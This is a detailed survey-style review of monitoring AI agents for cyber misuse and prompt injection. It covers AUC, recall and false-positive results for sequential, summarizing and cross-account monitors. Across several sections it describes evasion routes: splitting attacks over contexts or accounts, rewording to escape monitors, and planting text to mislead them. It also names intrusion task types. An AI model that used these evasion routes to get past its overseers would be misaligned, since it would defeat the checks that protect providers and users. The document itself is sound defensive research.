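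Setup details also affected the results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the sequential monitor, the AUC was 0.945 but recall was only 55 percent, because Haiku gave one whole-number score per message, whereas the locally run models' scores were averages of five. A threshold of 9 flagged 14 percent of the harmless runs, which was over the limit, and the next possible threshold, 10, missed almost half of the attacks. Another monitor fell to chance because the model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a score. This failure produced no error message. With reasoning switched off, the same monitor had an AUC of 0.967.

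### Judging the request or judging the action

Pramod and colleagues built the prompt-injection runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that do office work. The sequential monitor's AUC fell to 0.52 on these runs, because the planted instruction appears in the harmless runs as well as the harmful ones. The monitor gave 63 percent of the harmless runs the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below that.

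The action-judging monitor had an AUC of 0.985 on prompt injection, and its first flag fell inside the harm window in 95 percent of the harmful runs. Judging actions instead of content lowered AUC on split tasks by only 0.008. Pramod and colleagues also reworded one of the prompts from Chen and colleagues to ask about the agent's latest action, and let the monitor read the agent's messages as well as the user's and the tools'. With these changes, the monitor's AUC on prompt injection rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

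Prompt injection is a different problem from a customer trying to break into a network, but the same failure could affect ordinary security work. When an analyst asks an agent to explain a phishing email or summarize the logs of a past attack, the conversation fills with hostile text even though the agent does nothing harmful. A monitor that judges content would probably flag such work, but none of these tests measured how often that happens.

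### Flags on runs in which the model refused

Monitors also flagged many runs in which the agent declined to help. Pramod and colleagues tested this by copying harmful runs up to a chosen point and having the agent refuse there. When the agent refused at the start of the harm window, before doing anything harmful, the sequential monitor on Gemma 4 still flagged 95 percent of the runs. The action-judging monitor flagged 47 percent and the baseline 28 percent. All three used thresholds that flagged at most 10 percent of ordinary harmless runs.

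The two monitors raised flags for different reasons. The sequential monitor gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. An agent that declines usually explains its concern, for instance that the requests look like fraud, and a monitor that rates the intent of the requests counts this explanation as further evidence of bad intent. The action-judging monitor gave the refusals a score of 1, the lowest possible, but flagged the preparation that the agent had carried out earlier in the run.

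Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, although a provider may want to know about the attempt. The flags take up reviewers' time, but the 10 percent limit doesn't count them because it was set on ordinary traffic. If a model wrongly refuses part of a security professional's authorized test, a monitor that judges content may also treat the refusal as confirmation of an attack. A provider could reduce this risk by scoring the agent's actions to decide whether to stop a run, and recording refused requests separately for account review.

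### How far the results apply to intrusions

Pramod and colleagues give no separate results for cyber tasks, and Chen and colleagues give none in their headline figures. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, using difficult exercises from Cybench. These are capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. In one test, the attacker split an exercise into steps within a single context. A monitor running on GPT-4.1 mini caught essentially all of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 percent per session. On average, it flagged them while the agent was still obtaining access.

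This result is encouraging for monitors that read a whole context, but the task was easier than the one a provider faces. Brown and colleagues told the monitor to treat every exploit exercise as forbidden, and the harmless traffic came from coding agents, web tasks and chat. The monitor therefore only had to distinguish hacking from other work. Flagging an authorized penetration test would have counted as correct, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor could distinguish one from a break-in.

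Routine system administration can also look like an intrusion. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector for prompt injection, produced 14 false alarms in its test. Several of the false alarms on coding tasks involved applying security patches, running cleanup commands or inspecting logs, and an intruder who has just gained access may do similar things. The detector put the probability of an attack above 0.99 for 12 of the 14 runs, so a somewhat stricter threshold would not have removed them.

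The harmless runs in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues are ordinary multi-step tasks written by models, so the false-positive rates are probably lower than they would be in practice. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) compared 183 harmless conversations written by a model with 2,000 conversations from real users, and found that the synthetic ones overstated a detector's performance. The synthetic conversations were short, polished and on topic, with none of the emotional or sensitive material that real users bring. A provider would need records of real system administration and authorized security testing to measure a realistic false-positive rate for cyber monitoring.

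Simulated tools also limit the evidence. Gemma 4 made up every tool result in the split-task runs after being shown the harmful goal, so the results could have contained clues for the monitors. To check this, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful runs without showing Gemma 4 the goal. The sequential monitor flagged 40 of the new runs and 42 of the originals, so showing the goal seems to explain little of the monitor's success.

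The simulated tests could not show how the monitors would handle the failures that occur on a real system, because a simulated command fails only if the model generates an error. On the working services that Kothamasu and colleagues used, the six agents that refused most of the undivided tasks still failed to complete 32 to 57 percent of the split ones, mostly because of execution errors such as malformed commands. A real intrusion is likely to contain failed commands, repeated attempts and dead ends, which could hide the attacker's purpose or reveal it. The simulated setting also made some harm too obvious. The agent's fixed list of 25 tools included one for creating viruses, and a call to that tool is much easier to recognize than the same work done through a command line.

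Models also wrote the labels. Claude Opus 5 marked where each harm window opens, and it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task runs. Pramod and colleagues left these runs out of recall and interval credit but kept them in the AUC. When a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled 40 of the runs, it chose exactly the same message in 27. The disagreements were mainly about whether a given action was harmful. This would be even harder to judge for an intrusion, because the same login is harmful or harmless depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. Errors in these labels affect interval credit directly, while recall depends only on whether a run counts as harmful.

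The greatest uncertainty is about attackers who adapt. Pramod and colleagues ran a small test in which a model reworded the text of runs that the monitor had already caught. The model could read the monitor's reasons and had up to five attempts per run, but it could not change the agent's actions. It escaped the sequential monitor in 2 of 40 split-task runs and 5 of 40 injection runs. With the threshold set at the 10 percent limit, it escaped the action-judging monitor in 1 of 40 split-task runs and none of the injection runs.

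A real attacker can change the actions as well as the words, and tests that allow this have produced much worse results for monitors. SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, contains 40 attacks written to evade monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials. In those attacks the agent was the adversary and chose its own actions. A customer who directs an intrusion has less control over what the agent does, but can rephrase a request, reorder the steps and try again after a block, so the rate of evasion could fall anywhere between the earlier result and this one.

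## Hierarchical summarization and its test on computer-use agents

A monitor that reads one run at a time can miss harm that only shows up across hundreds of runs. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Clicking a button on a website is harmless in itself and may be part of testing a page, but a customer who has the model click on adverts all day may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for such patterns.

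### From single interactions to a report on an account

The method starts with an interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's reply, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A language model summarizes it in a few hundred tokens under fixed headings, including what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Sumers and colleagues have not published the summarizer's exact instructions because an attacker could use them to mislead it.

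The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down the account's activity by type, analyses the possible harms and cites representative interactions. The instructions define tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the account to a tier. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which accounts a person should review.

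Reviewers read the usage summary first. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the account's other interactions. Anthropic warns or bans users whose violations the reviewers confirm.

For example, suppose an account has 400 interactions averaging 50,000 tokens each, and the model can read 200,000 tokens at a time. The model could read only four of the original interactions together. If each interaction summary takes 300 tokens, all 400 summaries fit, with 80,000 tokens to spare.

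| Stage in the illustration | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 400 interaction summaries | 20,000,000 | 120,000 |
| One usage summary | 120,000 | 1,500 |

The method mainly saves human time. A 1,500-token report takes about five minutes to read, while the 20 million tokens behind it would take roughly 1,000 hours. The method still takes a lot of compute because a model has to read everything once. The second stage adds less than 1 percent to that reading.

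Agent runs can make the first stage much more expensive, because an agent's software typically resends the whole history with every call to the model. If a provider summarized every call in the earlier 200-step example, the summarizer would read about 20 million tokens instead of 200,000. Summarizing only the last call would avoid this, as long as the agent's software had not trimmed the history along the way.

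### Harms that a count of flags does not reveal

Providers usually look for harmful accounts by running a classifier on each interaction and counting how many it flags. Suppose one customer has an agent click 400 buttons on the test version of his own website, and another has it click 400 adverts on 60 sites he doesn't own. The classifier evaluates each click separately and gives it a low score, so both customers have a violation rate of zero. Adding up the scores doesn't distinguish the customers either, because their scores are the same. A model that reads summaries of all 400 clicks can identify which sites the agent clicked on and how often, provided the summaries include the sites.

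Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance, whereas a classifier generally learns to detect a fixed set. Sumers and colleagues told their summarizer to flag plainly harmful use even if their list of harms didn't cover it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list. This single success doesn't show how many unlisted harms the summarizer missed. The alternative is for people to read traffic that no classifier flagged, which Sumers and colleagues consider impractical at Anthropic's scale and a possible threat to privacy.

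Anthropic uses the method alongside classifiers. When it launched computer use, it relied on classifiers and instructions to the model to prevent harms it had foreseen, such as creating social media accounts. It used summaries to look for new harms.

Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which summarizes interactions from many users and groups similar ones into clusters. The paper *Clio* (2024) describes using it to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation reveals, and to watch for unexpected problems when the company launches new capabilities. Clio might show that many accounts are sending nearly identical requests, while hierarchical summarization examines what one account has been doing. The online monitor that Brown and colleagues built also uses clusters to carry evidence of misuse from one account to another.

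### What Anthropic checked

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original text, using both real traffic and the company's own test attacks. They graded each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and for completeness (it included everything important). Counting "Mostly" as a pass, they found 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough.

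These percentages measure the quality of the summaries, not recall or precision for misuse, and Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries were rated. Even when a summary is accurate, the next stage can put the account in the wrong tier. They say they measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against human judgment and adjusted the instructions to improve them, but they don't publish the results or a false-positive rate.

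Recall would also be hard to measure because reviewers opened the original interactions only when the usage summary already looked suspicious. If the summaries of an intrusion omitted the telling details, the reviewer would have judged the account harmless without seeing the originals. The system would appear to have made no mistake when measured against that judgment. To estimate recall without bias, people would have to read the original interactions of some accounts that the system had cleared, which raises the privacy problem again.

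The traffic in this first use contained little serious harm. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues saw was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. High ratings on such traffic are weak evidence that summaries of a break-in would be good, because a single address or password in a break-in may matter more than everything around it.

Anthropic has since applied the method to cyber misuse, where Sumers and colleagues were already introducing it so that specialists could review patterns of use and refine their understanding of the threats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that investigators used hierarchical summarization and Clio, together with classifiers, to search large volumes of conversations, partly to find harms that the company's standard detection had missed. This shows that investigators find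 the method useful, but Anthropic has not reported how many of the intrusions in its traffic the method catches.

### The tasks in CUAHarm

An independent test of the idea comes from Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful tasks that an agent carries out on a Linux computer isolated from real systems. The tasks are much closer to intrusion than those in most misuse benchmarks:

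- Credential theft includes finding all the private keys stored on the machine, which a user needs to log in to other systems.
- Privilege escalation includes adding a hidden user with full control of the system.
- Network exploitation includes creating a program that connects a victim's machine back to the attacker's.
- Forensic evasion includes deleting the system logs so that nobody can recover them.

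Other tasks involve cracking the password of a confidential file, falsifying a company's revenue figure or overloading a machine until it stops responding. Another 52 prompts are requests for familiar kinds of harmful content, such as fake news or instructions for making drugs.

The agent works from the command line and has the system password. It can take up to 15 steps, and then a program checks the state of the machine, for instance whether the firewall is off. Tian and colleagues tested nine models as agents, running each model once per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90 percent of the 52 computer tasks and refused 2 percent. GPT-5 completed the fewest, 42 percent, and refused 56 percent.

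Each CUAHarm task is at most a short piece of an intrusion. The user states it openly in one instruction and then takes no further part. CUAHarm therefore tests whether a monitor recognizes a harmful computer task, which is easier than recognizing an intrusion deliberately split into innocent-looking requests.

### How often the monitors flagged the tasks

Tian and colleagues used GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet as monitors. In the basic design, the monitor judges the run after each step, and a single flag marks the whole task as malicious. The monitor saw only the agent's commands in one condition, and also saw the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning in the other. The table averages the results over the nine agents.

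| Monitor | Computer tasks, commands only | Computer tasks, with instruction and reasoning | Common harmful prompts, with instruction and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% | 91% |
| Average | 65% | 77% | 94% |

The 77 percent described as "monitoring accuracy" in the paper's abstract is recall. Every task in the monitoring test was harmful, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. This also makes the ranking of the four monitors uncertain, because GPT-4o may have come first only because it flags more readily.

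To check whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was failing harmful tasks through refusal or lack of skill, Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions with the same structure and difficulty. The model refused none of them, and its success rate rose from 60 to 83 percent. The researchers report no monitoring results for these harmless tasks. Such results could have supplied a false-positive rate, and would have been a demanding test of whether the monitors could distinguish harmful from legitimate administration.

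Another benchmark of computer-use agents, *OS-Harm*, does compare an automated judge with human reviewers. The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.79 against the reviewers' verdicts on whether each run was safe. F1 combines precision and recall, so a judge with 79 percent of each would score 0.79. Unlike the CUAHarm figure, F1 falls when the judge raises false alarms. But the benchmark's 150 tasks cover harassment, disinformation, data theft and other violations, so the score doesn't measure how well the judge detects intrusions specifically.

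### Why reasoning appeared to help so much

Showing the monitor the instruction and the agent's reasoning raised average recall from 65 to 77 percent. In one task, for example, the user asked the agent to copy pictures "stealthily" into another folder so that he could take them without permission later. Given only the commands, the monitor interpreted them as someone preparing pictures for upload and did not flag the run. With the reasoning included, it flagged the run and cited the word "stealthily" as evidence.

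That example also shows why the 77 percent may be too high for real intrusions. The important clue came from the user's description of the task, which the agent repeated in its reasoning. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage, described its work as defensive testing. When users hide their purpose this way, the monitor has to rely more on the commands, for which average recall was 65 percent.

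The agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In another task, the user told the agent to overheat the processor until the machine shut down. The monitor flagged the run as harmful when given only the commands, but classified it as a legitimate stress test when also given the reasoning.

The gain also comes partly from how the researchers counted tasks. They left out tasks that the agent refused at once from the commands-only condition, because there were no commands to judge, but kept them in the other condition. GPT-5 refused 29 of the 52 tasks and acted on 23, yet the GPT-4o monitor flagged 42, so at least 19 of the flags must have been for refused tasks. Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors flag refusals, and here those flags raise the reported detection rate.

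Refusals affect the comparison less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, which refused at most one task each. Average recall rose from 72 to 74 percent for these three agents and from 62 to 78 percent for the other six. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, because Llama 3.3 70B refused just five tasks and recall on its runs still rose by 13 percentage points. But the benefit of reading an agent's reasoning is probably smaller than the overall averages suggest.

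### The gain from summarizing

Tian and colleagues then replaced the step-by-step monitor with one modelled on Anthropic's method, which summarizes each interaction, combines the summaries into a report, and judges that report. They report an improvement of "up to 13%" in tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and monitor.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 13 percent gain is relative or in percentage points. With access to the agent's reasoning, the step-by-step monitor had flagged 39 of this agent's 52 tasks, or 75 percent. From that baseline, a gain of 13 percentage points would bring recall to about 88 percent, or seven more tasks, while a relative gain of 13 percent would bring it to about 85 percent, or five more. If the baseline was instead the 64 percent recall without reasoning, adding 13 points would give 77 percent, barely better than the step-by-step monitor with reasoning.

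An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of only 3.9 percent for the same pair of models. That matches two more tasks out of 52, so the figure was probably in percentage points. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, since the agent attempted each task only once. The starting figure of 75 percent is imprecise too, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 85 percent. Summarizing may also just have made the monitor flag more often.

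Anthropic uses summaries mainly because an account's traffic is too long to read at once, and the experiment also doesn't test that case. Most of the agents in CUAHarm used 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens on the entire benchmark, or about 9,000 to 26,000 per computer task, even counting the history sent again at each step, so any of the monitors could have read a whole run directly. The gain may therefore come from judging the run as a whole instead of after each step, and a monitor that read the full record once at the end might have done as well. No task involved harm that appears only across many interactions, as in a click farm, so the result provides almost no evidence about how well the method works for its intended use.

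### What a summary can lose

Suppose an agent finds a database password in a file on one company server, uses it to log in to a second server, and copies the customer records to an outside address. A summarizer might write that the user wanted to move a database and the agent connected to two servers and completed the export. This summary omits where the password came from and where the records went, which are the two strongest signs of theft. Yet nothing in it is invented, and a rater could well call it mostly complete.

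Summaries can easily omit targets because the name of a machine looks like a minor detail in any one interaction. If 30 summaries each mention "a company server", the model writing the usage summary can't distinguish a user who worked on one server 30 times from one who broke into 30 different servers. It also can't compare the machines with those a penetration tester had permission to test.

The second stage can lose the order of events. Sumers and colleagues ask for a breakdown by type of use, which suits a click farm, where one activity repeats, but an intrusion moves from one activity to another. If the report lists network scanning, password checks and database exports as separate categories, a reader may not see that the user did them in that order against the same company over three days.

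Authorization is a different problem, because a summary can present a user's claim as fact. For example, a user might write that he works for a security firm and has the client's permission. If the interaction summary records his intent as "authorized security testing", it doesn't show the next model that the only evidence was the user's word. GTG-1002's false claims could have passed through both stages in this way. The summarizer would need to write that the user claimed permission, and note whether anything in the run supported or contradicted the claim.

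Even a low rate of poor summaries matters more for detecting an intrusion than for detecting a click farm. At Anthropic's rate of 2 percent, about eight of the 400 summaries in the illustration would be too incomplete to judge harm. The click farm would be just as visible without those eight clicks. But if the evidence of an intrusion lies in ten interactions, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of their summaries is inadequate. This assumes that failures are independent and equally likely for every summary. Long technical runs may well be harder to summarize than short ones, which would raise the chance.

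Citations to the original interactions protect customers from false accusations. About 4 percent of the summaries were not accurate enough, and a summary that wrongly mentions a stolen password could make an honest administrator look like a thief. A reviewer who opens the cited interaction will see that the password isn't there, and can also check exact commands, machines and times before deciding on a ban.

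They help much less with evidence that the summaries left out. The model can cite only interactions that look relevant in its summaries, and reviewers open originals only for accounts that already look suspicious. The random sample adds a little protection. If three of the 400 interactions contain the missing evidence and the reviewer opens 20 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 14 percent.

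A summarizer built for security work could lose less information. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), which concerns tools for defenders and not misuse monitoring, includes a summarizer whose instructions require every summary to keep the victims, the chain of exploits, the attackers' techniques and the indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a malicious program's address. It can also arrange a summary as a timeline. A monitoring provider could adopt the same requirements and use ordinary software to copy machine names, account names and times from the tool calls, so that these details would not depend on the summarizer.

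A monitor can also keep the original wording by quoting it. The extract-and-evaluate monitor tested by Pramod and colleagues does this, and it lost little accuracy on split tasks. The model that picks the quotes still has to identify suspicious passages, which is harder when an interaction looks harmless unless it is compared with another from the previous week.

Keeping more detail uses up some of the space that summarizing saves. In the illustration, adding 200 tokens of commands, machine names and times to each summary would bring the total for 400 interactions to 200,000 tokens. That would fill the model's context, leaving no room for instructions. The provider would then have to use a model with a longer context or review the account in batches, which could put the theft of a password and its use in different batches.

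## Tests with work spread over several contexts and accounts

Summarizing an account's traffic helps only if the provider has kept that traffic and knows which parts belong together. An attacker can make both harder by continuing a task in a fresh context (a context reset). A monitor limited to one context then has no evidence from the earlier ones. Researchers have built monitors that carry evidence from one context to the next, and in tests these catch more attacks than monitors without memory. But nearly all the tests used simulated traffic, and the false-positive rates were still far too high for a provider where attacks are rare.

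### What a context reset removes

Suppose a user has an agent search a company server on Monday, and the agent finds a database password in a configuration file. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation, pastes in the password and asks the agent to log in and export a table. A monitor that reads only Tuesday's conversation has no record of the request to search the server, or of the tool result that showed where the password came from. It also has no record of the score it gave Monday's run. If that score was 6 out of 10, just below its threshold, and Tuesday's run also scores 6, the monitor can't use the first score when deciding whether to flag the second run.

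Splitting the work hides the same evidence from the model doing it, so the model refuses less. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. The attack succeeded in 18.7 percent of trials when a single prompt contained every step, in 26 percent when the steps came in sequence in one conversation, and in 37.4 percent when each step went to a fresh agent. Two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase.

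The user still remembers everything and has to carry results from one context to the next. In the example, the same password appears in both conversations, and a provider that compares them can find it. The difficulty of the comparison depends on how the user divided the work. Separate conversations on the same account share an identifier and are dated, so the provider can put them in order. Several agents under one account also share an identifier, but they may work at the same time, so a monitor has to combine runs that are still in progress. If the work is spread over several accounts, the provider must first infer that they belong together, and it may be wrong.

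### How weak evidence adds up

Joining contexts can turn signs that are individually almost worthless into strong evidence. Suppose that the prior odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that some sign, such as testing whether a password works, appears in 30 percent of attackers' sessions and 10 percent of innocent users' sessions. Each session with the sign then triples the odds. After n such sessions,

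odds = (1 / 10,000) × 3ⁿ and probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Sessions with the sign | Odds | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.0243 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 0.6561 | 40% |

A monitor that judges each session separately is limited to the result in the first row, however many sessions there are. A monitor that keeps one record per account is limited in the same way if an attacker spreads the eight sessions over eight accounts.

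The calculation assumes that sessions are independent given whether the user is an attacker. This is often false because users have habits and jobs. For example, a penetration tester tests passwords in nearly every session. If the sign appears in either all of a user's sessions or none, the first session triples the odds and the other seven add nothing, which leaves the probability at 0.03 percent instead of 40 percent.

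A wrong link does even more damage. Suppose 80 people in an office share one internet address and have one session each. By chance, about eight of the sessions will show the sign. A monitor that treats the address as one user and adds up only the suspicious sessions will calculate a 40 percent probability of an attack. But each of those eight people has only a 0.03 percent chance of being an attacker, so the chance that any of them is one is about 0.24 percent. If the provider bans everyone at that address, it will almost certainly ban 80 innocent people.

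Counting the other 72 sessions would correct the mistake. Each session without the sign multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so 72 of them would bring the office's probability far below its starting value. But an attacker could then avoid suspicion by adding harmless sessions. Designers of these monitors therefore tend to keep the suspicious material, discard the rest, and use a language model or a fixed list of requirements to decide whether the pieces fit together.

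### Memory within one account

A simple form of memory keeps each user's most suspicious requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests, kept up to 30 with the highest suspicion scores and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller guard model they had trained on the same kind of attack, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the gain depended on the model's ability to connect the requests. Large amounts of harmless filler still increased false alarms considerably. The test used questions about biology and cybersecurity and included no intrusions by agents.

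Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a list of attack components for each user. Experts first divide each known kind of attack into the components it needs. After every session, a language model reads what the agent produced and identifies the components in it, and software adds them to the user's list. Magnet flags the user once the list contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. Each component counts only once, so ten sessions on the same harmless login page count the same as one. Magnet ignores the user's stated purpose, which an attacker can easily invent.

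Isak and Dressman compared it with two alternatives on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three.

| Detector | What it carries between sessions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | The list of components | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having any memory. The last two detectors differ by three percentage points, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were harmful, and that difference could be due to chance. Magnet did better when the researchers added many copies of one session to the history. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall was 66 percent, while the compression detector's was 43 percent because the copies had filled its 20 places.

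The precision figures come from a balanced test set. If exactly half the scenarios were harmful, Magnet flagged about 3.6 percent of the harmless ones and the per-session detector about 1.8 percent, so part of Magnet's higher recall may come from flagging more readily. The harmless scenarios were ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, and included no legitimate security work. This omission matters because components never leave the list, so legitimate work can build up on it. A web developer could build a login page in March, write code to send email in June and ask about hosting in September, and a penetration tester could complete the list for an intrusion in a single week.

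A detector can miss attacks even when it reads every message. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares a judge that reads one session at a time with a model that reads all the sessions in one long prompt. Azarafrooz tested both on a set that buried attacks in other traffic and on a set he had reworded to make single sessions look harmless. Both had roughly half as much recall on the second set. The full record fit easily into the model's context, so missing text did not cause the drop. A version that kept only the 50 most informative fragments had the highest recall on both sets. The test is small, with 54 scenarios in each set and one family of models, and Azarafrooz warns against using its scores to predict detection rates on real traffic. But it suggests that a provider with complete logs still has to select the right fragments before a model can recognize the attack.

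### Clustering traffic across accounts

None of these designs helps if the attacker uses several accounts. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a stateful monitor that looks for related activity across all of a provider's users in real time. To test it, they spread hacking exercises over separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

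The stateful monitor processes each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the context into a list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Software compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier contexts. It adds the context to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
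4. If the evidence passes certain thresholds, a language model reads the most suspicious contexts in the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The fourth step runs when the request itself has a high score, though not high enough for an outright refusal, or when enough moderate suspicion has built up in the cluster. To check the second condition, the software adds up the highest scores in the cluster and also requires a minimum number of contexts above a set level. For example, if the operator required three contexts scoring at least 0.4 with a total of at least 1.5, then three accounts with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would trigger a review, although none would alone.

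Adding up scores this way has the same weakness as the odds calculation, because eight innocent users could also fill a cluster. The language model's review is meant to catch that error. The model is instructed to treat the scores as hints, to give more weight to a pattern that recurs in several sessions than to repetition within one, and to allow isolated, educational or defensive activity.

Clustering reduces the computation needed to check a new request. If a provider had 1,000,000 earlier transcripts in 5,000 clusters, it would compare the request with 5,000 cluster centres instead of 1,000,000 transcripts. As in any cascade, only a few requests go on to the language model, the step that takes the most computation. Brown and colleagues found that about 99 percent of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor alone. The remaining 1 percent took longer, and on a real service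 they would probably include many requests from security professionals.

### Results against a standard monitor

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They used either 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini for their judgments. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

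| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At equal false-positive rates, memory across accounts raised recall by about 11 percentage points in the larger stream, which is five or six attacks out of 50. At equal recall, it halved the false alarms. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, that is a drop from about 2,450 wrong refusals (9.01 percent) to about 1,170 (4.30 percent). The stateful monitor costs more to run because it also needs embeddings, storage and extra reviews. A provider could instead spend the extra money on a better model for the standard monitor, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether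 that would work as well.

They also report that the stateful monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. In the larger stream, their measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one, though 25 harmful steps can be most of a break-in. The stateful monitor also had higher recall at that setting, 85.0 percent compared with 68.3 percent. The measure counts a missed attack as taking the full length of its run to detect, so some of the 30 percent comes from missing fewer attacks, not from catching the same attacks sooner. The two monitors' false-positive rates may also have differed.

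Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, but the rates in the table come from different settings and can't be used to measure by how much. One likely reason for the decline is that more harmless conversations resemble pieces of an attack and end up in the same clusters. A large provider would probably also have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. At 10,000 to 1, even the setting with the 1.47 percent rate would wrongly refuse about 147 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

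### Two months of attempts to evade it

Six red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) then spent two months trying to evade successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker could not see. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers.

This exposed two failures. Superficial changes in wording could spread related work across neighbouring clusters and delay a review. Ambiguous material also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to several related clusters, removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious contexts.

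A monitor that reads text from many accounts also gives attackers a new target, since they can plant text to mislead it. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82 percent) in which the red-teamers tried this. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for distributed attacks but do not report how many of those it caught.

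In the reported tests, the monitor did flag distributed attacks more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. It also flagged ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, more often as related activity accumulated. The red-teamers reused variants of the same jailbreak, even under new identifiers, and the variants were grouped together. Within a single conversation, by contrast, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. These results support joining evidence across accounts, but the red-teamers averaged more than 30 attacks per session, and an intruder who makes a few careful attempts leaves much less evidence to join.

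### What can link one context to another

A user or account identifier is the easiest link to use because the provider already has it. It is less informative when the customer is a company whose app serves thousands of people, since all their requests arrive under one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page for developers recommends, but doesn't require, sending a stable, hashed identifier for each end user. Developers can send a session identifier for visitors who have not logged in, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, but a returning visitor may then look like someone new. New accounts and stolen credentials also break the link between one person's requests, while shared logins link the requests of unrelated people. A mistaken block can be hard to reverse, since OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, although it describes these blocks as a response to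 suspicious biological or chemical activity, not cyber misuse.

Shared infrastructure can link accounts that have different names. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. It linked the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints and internet addresses, which are harder to vary across accounts than user identifiers, but they did not test these links.

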